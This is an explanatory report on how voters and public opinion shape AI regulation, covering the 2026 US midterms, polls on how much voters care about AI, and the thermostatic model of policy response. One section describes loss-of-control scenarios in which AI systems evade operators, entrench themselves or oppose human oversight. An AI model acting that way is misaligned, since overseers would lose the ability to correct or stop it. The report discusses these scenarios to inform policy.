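# Elections and public opinion as slow levers over AI development and deployment

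## How can voters influence AI, and why does it take years?

People in a democracy can change how companies build AI, and where businesses and governments use it, through elections and public opinion. Voters seldom decide these questions directly, but they elect the legislators, governors and presidents who write the rules. Between elections, those officials watch the polls and try to avoid doing anything voters might punish. Either way, public concern has to pass through several steps before it changes anything inside a company, and most of those steps take months or years.

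American voters can influence more of the AI industry than voters in any other country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. The most recent evidence also comes from the US. In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress from President Donald Trump's party, after a campaign in which AI was an issue in many places for the first time.

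### From a worry to a changed product

Voters influence AI through a series of steps, any of which can fail. People notice a problem, form a view of it and care enough to act. They elect new officials or make current ones fear losing office, the officials pass a rule, an agency enforces it, and companies change what they do.

AI is easier to notice in some places than in others. People who live near a data centre, a warehouse of servers that run AI, can see it and may blame it for their electricity bills. Job applicants rejected by screening software get no sign that it exists. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes state lawmakers turning to areas like this, where Americans deal with AI and may not know it. A failed safety test inside a laboratory is even harder for the public to notice, unless the company publishes the result or an employee talks about it.

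People may notice something about AI but struggle to say what is wrong with it. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports on a discussion among pollsters, scholars and campaigners a week after the midterms. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, had heard focus groups call data centres "soulless" and wonder whether they would spread surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, found voters angrier about losing control over their lives than about any particular thing AI had done. Such concerns are hard to turn into a bill. Complaints about water and electricity are much easier to turn into rules, so people may get rules on those even where their deeper worry was about work or surveillance.

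Then voters have to care about AI enough for it to affect their vote. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. In Cygnal's post-election polling, AI came last among the things that drove votes, at 1%. Yet when the firm asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A person can want strict rules for AI and still vote on the price of groceries. Observers disagree about how far this held in 2026. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local contests. Those contests included ballot measures, in which voters decide questions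 of law or policy directly. The side opposing data-centre development won 40 of 41 of these measures, by Mills's count. A ballot measure lets people vote on one issue without weighing it against others, which may explain much of the difference between these results and the 1% in Cygnal's polling.

Voters can influence officials by replacing them or by making them fear losing office. In Texas, Ohio and Georgia, Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won governorships that Republicans had long held, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Fear works sooner, because an official can change position before anyone votes. Mamo pointed to Greg Abbott of Texas, who lost, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who won; both governors grew more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. Mamo had not seen either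 man's private polling, so he was inferring that they feared voters. *Responsiveness* is political scientists' term for how far policy follows shifts in public opinion, whether officials act from conviction or fear. It is weakest when a single vote has to express opinions on dozens of subjects, because the winner can then interpret the result almost any way.

An official who is willing to act still needs a majority, and often another official's consent. In September 2026, as public warnings about AI multiplied, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Congress had not done so when CBS News published *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. States have moved faster, although Levy recounts that governors vetoed or otherwise derailed several of their earlier and broader bills.

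State laws also face *preemption*, a rule by which national law overrides state law, or state law overrides local law. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Preemption can give voters more influence over companies if the national rule is strict, because that rule applies in every state at once. If the national rule is weak or absent, preemption blocks the level of government that had been responding. Rijo judges in *Democrats win Congress* (2026) that the midterm result upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws.

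*White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a Utah case that involved several of these steps. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, sponsored a bill on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It failed in the Utah Senate in 2026 after a letter from the Trump administration. Fiefia then unseated a state senator. Whatever part AI played in that race, voters gave him a seat in the chamber that had stopped his bill, and the earliest he can use it is the 2027 session. Even this quick political recovery took about a year, and it has not yet produced a law.

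Once a law passes, enforcing it requires staff who understand AI systems and have a legal right to inspect them. Nick Penniman, founder of the reform group Issue One, wants a dedicated federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them. Some rules would be hard for any agency to apply. Mamo raised the idea of rules on AI-related layoffs but conceded that an inspector would have difficulty establishing whether someone lost a job because of AI or because of poor quarterly results.

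Companies can comply with a rule, comply only on paper, challenge it in court or move the work elsewhere. They can also change their behavior before any rule exists. Hashim expects AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation simply because Congress has changed party control and a Democrat may win the presidency in 2028.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven steps has an independent 80% chance of succeeding. The chance that all seven succeed is then 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Real steps are not independent, and this probably makes the chance higher, since an issue that people care about intensely gets more press, more frightened officials and better-funded enforcement all at once. Strong public concern may also shorten the delay at each step, but the delays still add up.

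### The calendar

| Who faces voters | Regular term | When voters get a say |
|---|---|---|
| US House of Representatives | 2 years | All seats every second November, next in 2028 |
| US Senate | 6 years | About a third of seats every second November |
| US president | 4 years | November 2028 |
| European Parliament | 5 years | 2029 |
| Parliamentary governments, such as those of Germany and the UK | At most 4 or 5 years | At the end of the term, or earlier if the government falls |

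US voters who become concerned about an issue at a random moment wait, on average, one year for the next House election and two for the next presidential one. They often need to wait for the presidential election, because a president can veto a bill and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of the votes in both chambers, which seldom happens. *Regular Vetoes and Pocket Vetoes* (Stuessy, 2019), a Congressional Research Service brief, counts 245 regular vetoes from 1961 to July 2019, of which Congress overrode 38. If Congress has adjourned, the president can also stop a bill by leaving it unsigned, and Congress must then start again with a new one. The threat of a veto alone can make legislators weaken a bill before they send it to the president.

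The 2026 results show that even a large election win can leave a party short of the votes to override a presidential veto. On the morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might finish with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House, by some measures their best result since Watergate. With every member voting, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the party would be 11 short in the Senate and at least 29 short in the House. Even an ordinary bill usually needs 60 senators to end debate. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, stresses that Trump can still veto any federal AI bill. Hashim is more hopeful: he expects a strong bill to pass Congress early in 2027 and thinks Trump hates losing enough that he might sign something that would have been unthinkable a year earlier, though he says this is not guaranteed.

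An opposition Congress can use some powers without the president's signature. It can investigate, and a Senate majority can refuse to confirm the president's nominees. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, lists both, along with leverage over spending. These powers are available from January 2027, two months after the vote.

In the European Union the interval is longer. Voters elect the Parliament every five years, and the European Commission, which proposes nearly all EU laws, also serves a five-year term. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, after Europeans had elected another Parliament. Voters also have some influence between European elections, because national elections change the ministers who vote on EU laws.

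Parliamentary systems have no fixed minimum time between elections, and a government that loses the legislature's support can fall at any point in its term. Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, and Germans voted in February 2025, seven months ahead of schedule. But an early election can also set back a nearly finished law, because bills still before the old parliament lapse.

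### How much AI grows between elections

Growth in computing power is one way to compare the pace of AI with the pace of elections. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published in October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated for Epoch AI that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate holds, the computing power sold each quarter will grow about 6-fold in the two years between congressional elections and about 39-fold in the four years between presidential elections. It would grow nearly 16-fold during a three-year preemption of state laws.

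If sales of AI computing power grow steadily at 2.5-fold a year, the total ever sold grows about sixfold every two years. At each House election, roughly 84% of that total would have been sold since the previous one. When members of Congress who drafted a rule in their first months next faced voters, most of the industry's computing hardware would have been sold after they wrote it.

These calculations depend heavily on the growth rate. Growth was roughly 6-fold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they are not statistically significant. At 2-fold a year, growth would be 4-fold over two years and 16-fold over four. Other measures have grown faster. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

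Computing power is also not the same as ability, let alone danger. Thirty-nine times as many chips do not make a model thirty-nine times as capable, and much of the world's AI computing power sits outside the leading laboratories. The comparison also leaves out policy changes between elections, which the behaviour of the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania shows are possible. It does support the narrower conclusion that a rule that takes one or two electoral cycles to arrive will apply to a much larger industry than the one that prompted it. Legislators who set a numerical threshold or an agency's budget at today's scale should therefore expect to revise it.

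Voters may also slow the growth itself, because chips need data centres, which need permits and electricity. After the midterms, the bank Goldman Sachs warned investors in a note quoted by Hashim that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data-centre capacity. Analysts in Revell's report still expected AI spending to stay strong in 2027. If local opposition, through councils and county ballots, cut growth from 2.5-fold to 2-fold a year, total growth over four years would fall from 39-fold to 16-fold.

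### Sudden and gradual loss of control

How much the delay matters depends on what voters are trying to prevent. A remedy for a biased hiring tool or a noisy data centre still helps if it comes three years late. A harder case is *loss of control*, in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose behaviour they would reject. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a similar definition from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

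Loss of control over AI could be almost instantaneous or take years, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). In a sudden loss, a capable system might evade its operators and entrench itself before they could respond. In a gradual one, people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Researchers also distinguish active from passive loss of control by cause. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes active loss as AI systems circumventing or opposing human oversight, and passive loss as people delegating important decisions because competitors do so or because they trust the AI. Passive loss is likely to be gradual. Active loss could be sudden or gradual, since a system might also gather influence slowly.

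An AI emergency that lasts only days will end before voters can respond to it in an election. Legislators can pass emergency laws if they recognise the emergency, but officials would mostly have to rely on the powers, staff and technical means of shutdown they already had. Voters can influence these only beforehand. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford who took part in the discussion that Mills reports, favours testing AI systems before deployment and reporting incidents. Both measures help in such an emergency only if they are in force before it begins, and the elections that affect whether they are may take place years earlier, when the danger still looks hypothetical and voters pay it little attention.

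If people lose control to AI gradually, several elections can take place during the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one route, in which general-purpose AI displaces human labour and people then lose their autonomy. Workers would notice the displacement and could vote in response while they still had some influence over the outcome. A slow lever such as elections has its best chance of working in this case, though according to the gradual disempowerment argument, the same process would weaken that lever as it progressed.

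The two speeds can also combine. Small failures and dependencies may build up for years until some trigger causes a rapid collapse, a pattern that both 2025 papers include under accumulative loss of control. Voters' chance to act would then come during the build-up, when each problem looked like an ordinary complaint about jobs or unreliable software. Whether they had another chance after the collapse would depend on how much could be reversed. *Signals in the Noise* summarises a scheme from the research organisation Apollo Research that separates "bounded" loss of control, which is severe and difficult but not impossible to contain, from "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. After a bounded loss, an election could still change who was in charge of the repair.

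## What does the public want done about AI, and how much does it care?

Most people tell pollsters that they want rules for AI, but very few call it one of their country's biggest problems.

### Which policies people prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report on a survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, which the survey company Dynata ran in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale. Support was strong in every country, highest in China, the UK and the US and lowest in India and South Africa. Dynata recruits from online panels, so the sample probably misses many people who seldom go online, especially in the poorer countries.

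Survey respondents can agree that AI needs regulation without giving anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment to see what people would choose when they faced trade-offs. Respondents chose between proposals whose features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, would be developed by either governments or technology firms, and would apply either nationally or internationally. Before each set, respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks.

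Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. These figures understate the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. In the other 57%, where safety competed with innovation, the share choosing safety works out to about 61% (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 61% ≈ 56%). Respondents' preferences for government over company rules and for international over national ones were about a quarter as strong.

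Preferences about who should write the rules also varied by subject and country. Respondents wanted government rather than firms to write the rules for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between the two for AI at work. Americans preferred safety and government authority, and were divided between national and international rules. Brazilians slightly preferred letting technology firms regulate themselves.

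Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs prioritized safety less strongly than others did. Legislators and their advisers mostly belong to this group, so they may underestimate how many voters would accept slower innovation in return for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the US approach, which stresses innovation and leaves much to the market, fits public preferences less well than the EU's or China's, even among Americans.

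### How much voters care

Before the midterms, Gallup reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). Voters in both parties wanted the next Congress to work on costs and Iran (Associated Press, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, 2026). On election day, the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states produced a similar ranking (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). About 4 in 10 of them called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

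Measures of how much voters care about AI itself vary greatly with the question. In June 2026 the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to pick the biggest and second biggest issues from a list of 16. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) draws on exit polls, which survey people who have just voted. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* presents a poll for the Rainey Center, a policy group, on what voters expect of the next presidential candidates.

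| Poll | What voters had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | The biggest issue facing the country | AI: 1% |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | The biggest or second biggest issue | AI: 4% |
| Cygnal, after the election, in Mills | What drove their vote | AI: 1%, last on the list |
| CBS News exit polls, November 2026 | Whether AI data centres were a factor in their vote | A major factor for over half |
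| Rainey Center, in Harbath | Whether 2028 candidates need a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection | Essential or important: 81% |

These results are compatible because voters who rate issues separately can call many of them important, while those who can pick only one have to put AI ahead of the cost of living, which 29% of Echelon's respondents chose. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters told the Pew Research Center the economy was very important to their vote, and they could say the same about several other issues. The CBS question also named data centres, which people may know from their own county, though CBS News notes that data centres were not voters' most crucial issue.

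Officials deciding whether to defy public opinion on AI should give most weight to the forced choices, because an election is also a forced choice. But an issue that scores 1% can still hurt a politician. In Echelon's poll, taxes also scored 1% as the biggest issue and 4% on the combined measure, yet few politicians would think it safe to raise everyone's taxes. Voters may ignore an issue while policy on it seems tolerable, but punish a politician who makes that policy worse.

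Salience can also change quickly. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), 1,146 adults polled in early December 2025 listed in their own words up to five problems they wanted the government to work on. The share who mentioned abortion or women's rights rose from 2% in 2020 to 16% in 2024, after the Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion, and then fell to 4% in 2025. A shock involving AI might raise concern just as sharply, and legislators might then have only a year or two to act before concern subsided.

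Government consultations offer a rough measure of how many people care enough about AI to act. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) counted 326 comments on a US consultation about AI models whose internal parameters anyone can download, or about one for every million Americans. Australia's consultation on responsible AI drew 510, about one for every 50,000 residents. Poor publicity explains part of the low turnout, since none of the governments in the study advertised its consultation widely. Respondents may have wanted different things from the wider public. Anonymous commenters in the US, for instance, argued strongly for open-source AI, which is hard to combine with strict control over who can use a model.

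### How firm these opinions are

Support for regulation depends partly on how pollsters ask about it. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement, especially one that mentions a benefit and no drawback. Morning Consult's *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025), published by the Alliance for American Manufacturing, an advocacy group, found that 73% of 1,800 registered voters agreed that data-centre projects should maximise job growth by using American-made materials. The statement mentions jobs but not what the materials would cost. The Rainey Center's question has a different weakness. It combines regulation with job protection, so the 81% can include voters who want only job protection.

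The same tendency may have affected Lundgren and Tallberg's ratings. Respondents rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint, including those that put innovation first or left the rules to technology firms. The researchers take this as a sign of broad support for regulation, but it could also mean that many people will approve of almost any proposal for regulating AI. The study's forced choices are better evidence because respondents could not agree with both proposals in a pair.

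People can also give answers that are hard to reconcile. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries by the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto. Respondents tended to say that the companies developing AI should regulate it, yet only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Perhaps many had never considered the question before the survey. A politician or an advertising campaign could probably change people's opinions about who should regulate AI without changing their distrust of the companies.

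However, ignorance about AI does not seem to explain the general demand for rules. Lundgren and Tallberg gave respondents three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, the AI company Anthropic and deepfakes. Respondents who knew more were more supportive of regulation, though the quiz was too short to show whether they understood particular policies.

No proposal in the experiment came with a price or a warning that a rival country might pull ahead. Opponents of a real bill would raise both, which would be a harder test of these opinions. The results hint that rivalry matters, since respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules, but those in the US and China, the two leading AI powers, did not. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to trade and environmental politics, where people's views follow their country's competitive position. The pattern suggests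 that the argument about losing a race to China would weaken American support for a treaty more than for domestic safety rules, for which the American preference was among the strongest in the survey.

Opposition to data centres appears firmer. Mills recounts that when Brent Buchanan's focus groups at Cygnal heard that data centres support services such as GPS and Netflix, some participants answered that those services already worked fine. Voters in local ballots also opposed development almost everywhere, even though rejecting a data centre can mean giving up tax revenue. Those voters were judging a particular building, and there has not yet been a comparable vote on testing AI models.

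### Whether AI has become a partisan issue

Views on regulating AI do not yet divide neatly into left and right. Contrary to their expectation, Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-leaning respondents did not favour government rules over company rules any more than right-leaning respondents did. Ideology did not predict general support for regulation either. But they pooled the seven countries and measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities. An American with conservative economic views is not necessarily a loyal Republican, so party loyalty could start to affect views on AI regulation even if ideology does not.

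The US election results also suggest agreement across parties, at least about data centres. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted to restrict them. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

CBS News (2026) also concludes that this opposition benefited Democrats, because most opponents backed them. It reports that in Ohio's Senate race, voters who opposed a local data centre chose the Democrat, Sherrod Brown. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because when large majorities oppose data centres, most of those opponents will back the winner of almost any race, whatever decided their votes. A better test would compare similar voters who disagree about data centres.

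Readers of polls could also mistake a difference in how much the parties care about AI for polarisation. Saad found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, so Democrats might care more about AI without disagreeing with Republicans about what to do.

An older German survey shows how party politics might shape views on AI regulation. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed 1,506 telephone interviews that the polling firm Forsa conducted for the federal government in June 2023. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on which parties people intended to vote for, and on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were too strict or not strict enough. The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, so people had a specific policy to judge. American views could divide in the same way once Congress debates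 a bill written by one party's leaders and opposed by the other's.

### From everyday harms to loss of control

People mostly bring up harms close to their own lives. Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, heard young union members in Michigan worry about what AI would do to careers they had just begun. Some feared taking on debt to learn a skill and then finding the job gone. Persily hears similar worries from Stanford students, including skilled programmers. Other people complain about electricity bills and water.

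Some people do mention control, but they may not mean what AI researchers mean by it. In the German survey, people who saw AI as a risk explained why in their own words, and Cremaschi and colleagues grouped the answers into themes. One theme covers job losses and dehumanised work, and another combines loss of control, autonomy and freedom. The second would include both people who resent taking orders from scheduling software and people who fear that humans will be unable to shut down an AI system. The survey also asked whether people feared that AI would become uncontrollable, which is closer to the researchers' meaning, but the question didn't specify how that might happen.

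Everyday worries may still increase support for stricter rules in general. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people who expected AI to affect them personally preferred safety over innovation more strongly, as did people who found AI risky or unpredictable. The researchers could not assign these beliefs at random, so a general dislike of AI might explain both the worry and the preference. If the worry does cause the preference, someone who first worries about their job could come to support safety testing. But respondents had no clear preference for government rules over company rules in the workplace, so some worried workers might be content with promises from their employer.

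Whether such concern helps to prevent a loss of control depends on the rule it produces:

- **Electricity and water.** Limits on data centres slow the growth of computing power, whatever the voters' motive. Making operators pay for their own electricity would answer the complaint about bills and leave the AI systems unchanged.
- **Jobs.** Retraining helps displaced workers but does not affect how much authority companies give to AI. Limits on AI-related layoffs could slow a gradual handover of work, if regulators could enforce them.
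- **Harm to children and other users.** Liability gives companies a reason to test their products. Persily thinks existing liability law could handle some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. A court can award damages only after the harm, and only if courts still work and someone is left to sue.

Incident reporting and testing before deployment, which Persily also favours, could serve both purposes. An agency that examines chatbots for danger to children needs staff who understand AI models, and legislators could later ask the same staff to check whether a model evades human oversight. Legislators would have to give the agency that power explicitly, because a law about products for children would not normally let inspectors see a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, where a loss of control could also begin.

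If voters are mainly angry about electricity bills, lowering those bills could also remove the pressure for further action. But Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centres as a proxy for larger arguments about the future, including anger at technology billionaires and inequality. On that view, cheaper electricity would not satisfy people for long, and they might next demand rules on the companies.

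Nick Penniman of Issue One does not want to depend on that happening. He understands the case for starting with children, but argues against regulating AI one issue at a time because the technology will move too fast. Starting with children is probably the easier way to get a first law through Congress. Penniman's approach would address loss of control more directly, but legislators would have to act on a danger that few voters yet rank first among their concerns.

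## How does public opinion change policy, and with what delay?

Most polls on AI policy ask whether the government should do more or less, because few people could say exactly how strict the rules should be. Political scientists have decades of evidence on how such answers change when governments respond, mainly from public spending, where surveys and budgets both provide figures for most years. The leading explanation is the *thermostatic model*, in which the public wants more policy when it has too little and less when it has too much, and government adjusts in turn.

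Stuart Soroka, who developed the model with Christopher Wlezien, gives an example in the Niskanen Center podcast interview *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022). In 1980 Americans wanted much more defence spending. President Reagan raised it sharply, and over the next several years support for further increases fell. People could stop supporting increases without changing their minds about how large the defence budget should be.

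### The model's two equations

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, starts from a simple difference:

R = P* − P

P is the policy in place, such as the level of government spending on defence. P* is the level the public wants, which Wlezien takes to be the preference of the person in the middle, with half the public wanting more and half wanting less. R is the *relative preference*, P* minus P, which is positive when the public wants more than it has.

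Pollsters can measure R but seldom P*. The long-running American General Social Survey asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a given area. Researchers subtract the percentage who answer "too much" from the percentage who answer "too little" to get net support, their measure of R. They also need substitutes for P*. Wlezien used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union when he studied defence, and their expectations about the economy when he studied social programmes.

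Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, write the model as two equations that researchers can estimate from yearly data:

Rₜ = a + bPₜ + cWₜ + eₜ

ΔPₜ = d + gRₜ₋₁ + hGₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The first equation describes *public responsiveness*, or how opinion reacts to policy. W stands for the substitutes for P*, and b should be negative, because people ask for less of an increase once they have received one. The second describes *policy representation*, or how policy reacts to opinion. ΔP is the change in policy since last year, R is last year's relative preference, and G is the party that was in power. If g is positive, policy moves the way the public wanted whichever party governs, and h measures the effect of the party in power. The letters a and d are constants, and e and u cover everything else.

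A positive g does not prove that officials listened to voters. Wlezien and Soroka point out that both might have reacted to the same event. For instance, the public and the government could each respond to a foreign threat by separately concluding that the country needs a larger army.

### How much policy moves, and how soon

Wlezien found that the US public reacted strongly to defence budgets between 1977 and 1991. When Congress raised defence appropriations by 1%, net support for further increases fell by 2.7 points. The same percentage rise in social appropriations lowered net support by only 0.18 points. People mostly reacted to the total for social programmes rather than to each one.

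Soroka and Wlezien (2004) estimated both equations for the US, Britain and Canada, using data from between 1976 and 2002, but had no British series on welfare. Their working paper, *Degrees of democracy*, preceded their 2010 book of the same name.

| Spending | Effect of an extra billion on net support that year | Effect of an extra point of net support on next year's spending | Share of the gap closed in a year |
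|---|---|---|---|
| US defence | −0.21 points | +$0.47 billion | 10% |
| US welfare | −0.77 points | +$0.38 billion | 29% |
| British defence | −15.0 points | +£0.03 billion | 44% |
| Canadian defence | −3.6 points | +C$0.03 billion (not statistically significant) | 9% |
| Canadian welfare | −1.2 points | +C$0.35 billion | 43% |

The amounts are in each country's own currency, adjusted for inflation, and can't be compared directly, because a billion pounds was a far larger part of Britain's defence budget than a billion dollars was of America's. The last column avoids this problem by multiplying the two estimates together. In US defence, one point of net support corresponded to nearly $5 billion of extra spending the public wanted, and the next budget supplied about half a billion of it.

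These shares are rough because each estimate rests on only 13 to 26 yearly observations, and the result for US defence depends on what else the equation includes. When Soroka and Wlezien added the national debt, the effect of opinion on defence spending fell to $0.09 billion per point and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The shares for the US and Canada may also be too low, because the effect of spending on opinion there partly carried over into later years.

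The president's party mattered too. At the same level of public support, the yearly change in US defence spending was about $12 billion lower under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones, and the change in welfare spending was about $7.5 billion higher. Net support would have to differ by about 26 points to affect defence spending as much as the president's party did.

The *policy lag*, the time between a change in public opinion and a change in rules that takes effect, looks short in these results. The public reacted to spending in the same year, and spending changed in response to opinion the year after. But governments have to pass a budget every year, while legislatures don't have to reconsider their AI rules annually. A year is therefore close to the shortest lag to expect for AI. The EU's AI Act took three years from proposal to entry into force, which may be more typical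 of a large new law.

Even on spending, the lag can be longer. *Dynamics of public opinion and policy response under proportional and plurality elections* (McGann, Dellepiane-Avellaneda and Bartle, 2022) compared the Netherlands and the UK from the 1970s to 2015. Dutch spending followed opinion closely, but the effect was strongest after three years. The researchers attribute the delay to negotiations among coalition parties, unions and employers.

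In Britain, the party in power affected non-defence spending much more than public opinion did. When opinion was neutral, Conservative governments cut this spending by about 0.9% of GDP a year and Labour governments raised it by about 0.6%. As the Conservatives cut, the public increasingly wanted more spending, yet McGann and colleagues estimate that the cuts would stop only once opinion was two standard deviations to the left of its average. Something close to this happened in the 1990s, after more than ten years of Conservative rule. Voters had kept the party in office partly because they doubted that Labour could manage the economy. Similarly, American voters who want stricter AI rules but choose a candidate based on the cost of living could wait a long time for those rules.

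### A gap that never closes

The following numbers are invented to show how the model behaves when the public's wishes change. Suppose a scale with no upper limit measures how strict AI rules are. The public wants rules at 60, and current rules are at 20. Each year the government closes a quarter of the previous year's gap, a rate within the range of the spending estimates. In the first case the public keeps wanting 60, and in the second it wants 10 more each year as AI grows more capable.

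| Year | Policy if the public always wants 60 | Gap | Level wanted if it rises by 10 a year | Policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 43.1 | 16.9 | 90 | 50 | 40 |

In the first case, the gap after t years is 40 × 0.75ᵗ, so it halves about every 2.4 years. In the second, each year the government removes a quarter of the gap, or 10, and the public's rising demands add 10 back. The gap stays at 40, so the rules are always as strict as the public wanted four years earlier.

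This would happen even if policy started out matching what the public wanted. If both began at 60, the gap would grow to 10, then 17.5, then 23.1, and continue towards 40. In general, the gap settles at the yearly rise in what people want divided by the share of the gap that government closes each year. If government closed half the gap each year, it would settle at 20 instead, and the rules would be two years behind what people want.

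The rules would have gone from 20 to 50 in three years, but polls could easily mislead campaigners into thinking that the government was ignoring them. Relative preference would be the same every year, so the share of people asking for stricter rules might barely change. McGann and colleagues distinguish responsiveness from *congruence*, which is whether policy matches what people want at a given time. In this example responsiveness is good and congruence is poor. Congruence matters more for preventing a loss of control, because safeguards that would have been strict enough four years ago may not contain a system built today.

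US spending offers some precedent for the public wanting a level that keeps rising. Wlezien says in the Niskanen Center interview that spending has to grow by 2% to 3% a year after inflation just to keep the public's demand for more from increasing. AI capabilities may change much faster than that, though people's wishes need not keep pace. If people grew used to AI or came to value it, the level they wanted could stop rising, and the gap would then start to close, as in the first case. A widening gap might also alarm voters enough to make the government act faster. But the gap could persist even if the public's wishes stayed the same, because rules written for chatbots weaken in practice as companies move to systems that the rules do not cover.

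### Does AI meet the model's conditions?

The thermostatic model does not hold for every issue. Voters have to care about the issue, have some idea of what the government has done, and know which government did it.

**Caring about the issue.** Soroka and Wlezien suggest multiplying the effect of opinion on policy by salience, measured from 0 to 1. If salience were 0.2 in the example above, the government would close only 5% of the gap a year, and the gap would take more than 13 years to halve even if nothing widened it. Poll figures do not convert directly to this scale, but an issue that 1% of voters call the country's biggest is unlikely to score high. Voters probably care enough about data centres in the places where companies want to build them, but probably not yet about rules on testing AI models. Attention after an incident may fade before a law passes.

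People learn about most policies from the news. Soroka and Wlezien collected coverage from 17 newspapers and six television stations going back to 1980, and counted sentences that reported spending going up or down. For defence, welfare and health, they found that coverage reflected real changes fairly well and that the public adjusted its preferences in response. They did not find this pattern for education or the environment. People also reacted more to coverage that had built up over several years than to the latest change, which adds to the delay.

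Changes in AI policy are harder to report than changes in any of these budgets. A newspaper can say that defence spending rose by 3%, but no such figure exists for a rule about when a company must test a model, and two experts may disagree about whether a new law is stricter than the old one. This lets politicians satisfy voters without doing much. If Congress passed a well-publicised AI safety law that no agency could enforce, people might believe that policy had become stricter and stop asking for more. Conversely, voters who never hear about an effective but technical rule will keep demanding action and give its sponsors no credit.

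Federalism makes it harder for people to know which government is responsible for a policy, because several governments act on the same problem. In *Federalism and Public Responsiveness to Policy* (2010), Wlezien and Soroka studied welfare in Canada, which the federal government and the provinces both fund. The survey asked specifically about federal spending, yet people's answers shifted just as much in response to changes in provincial spending. A province that spent more could therefore reduce the pressure on the federal government even if federal policy had not changed.

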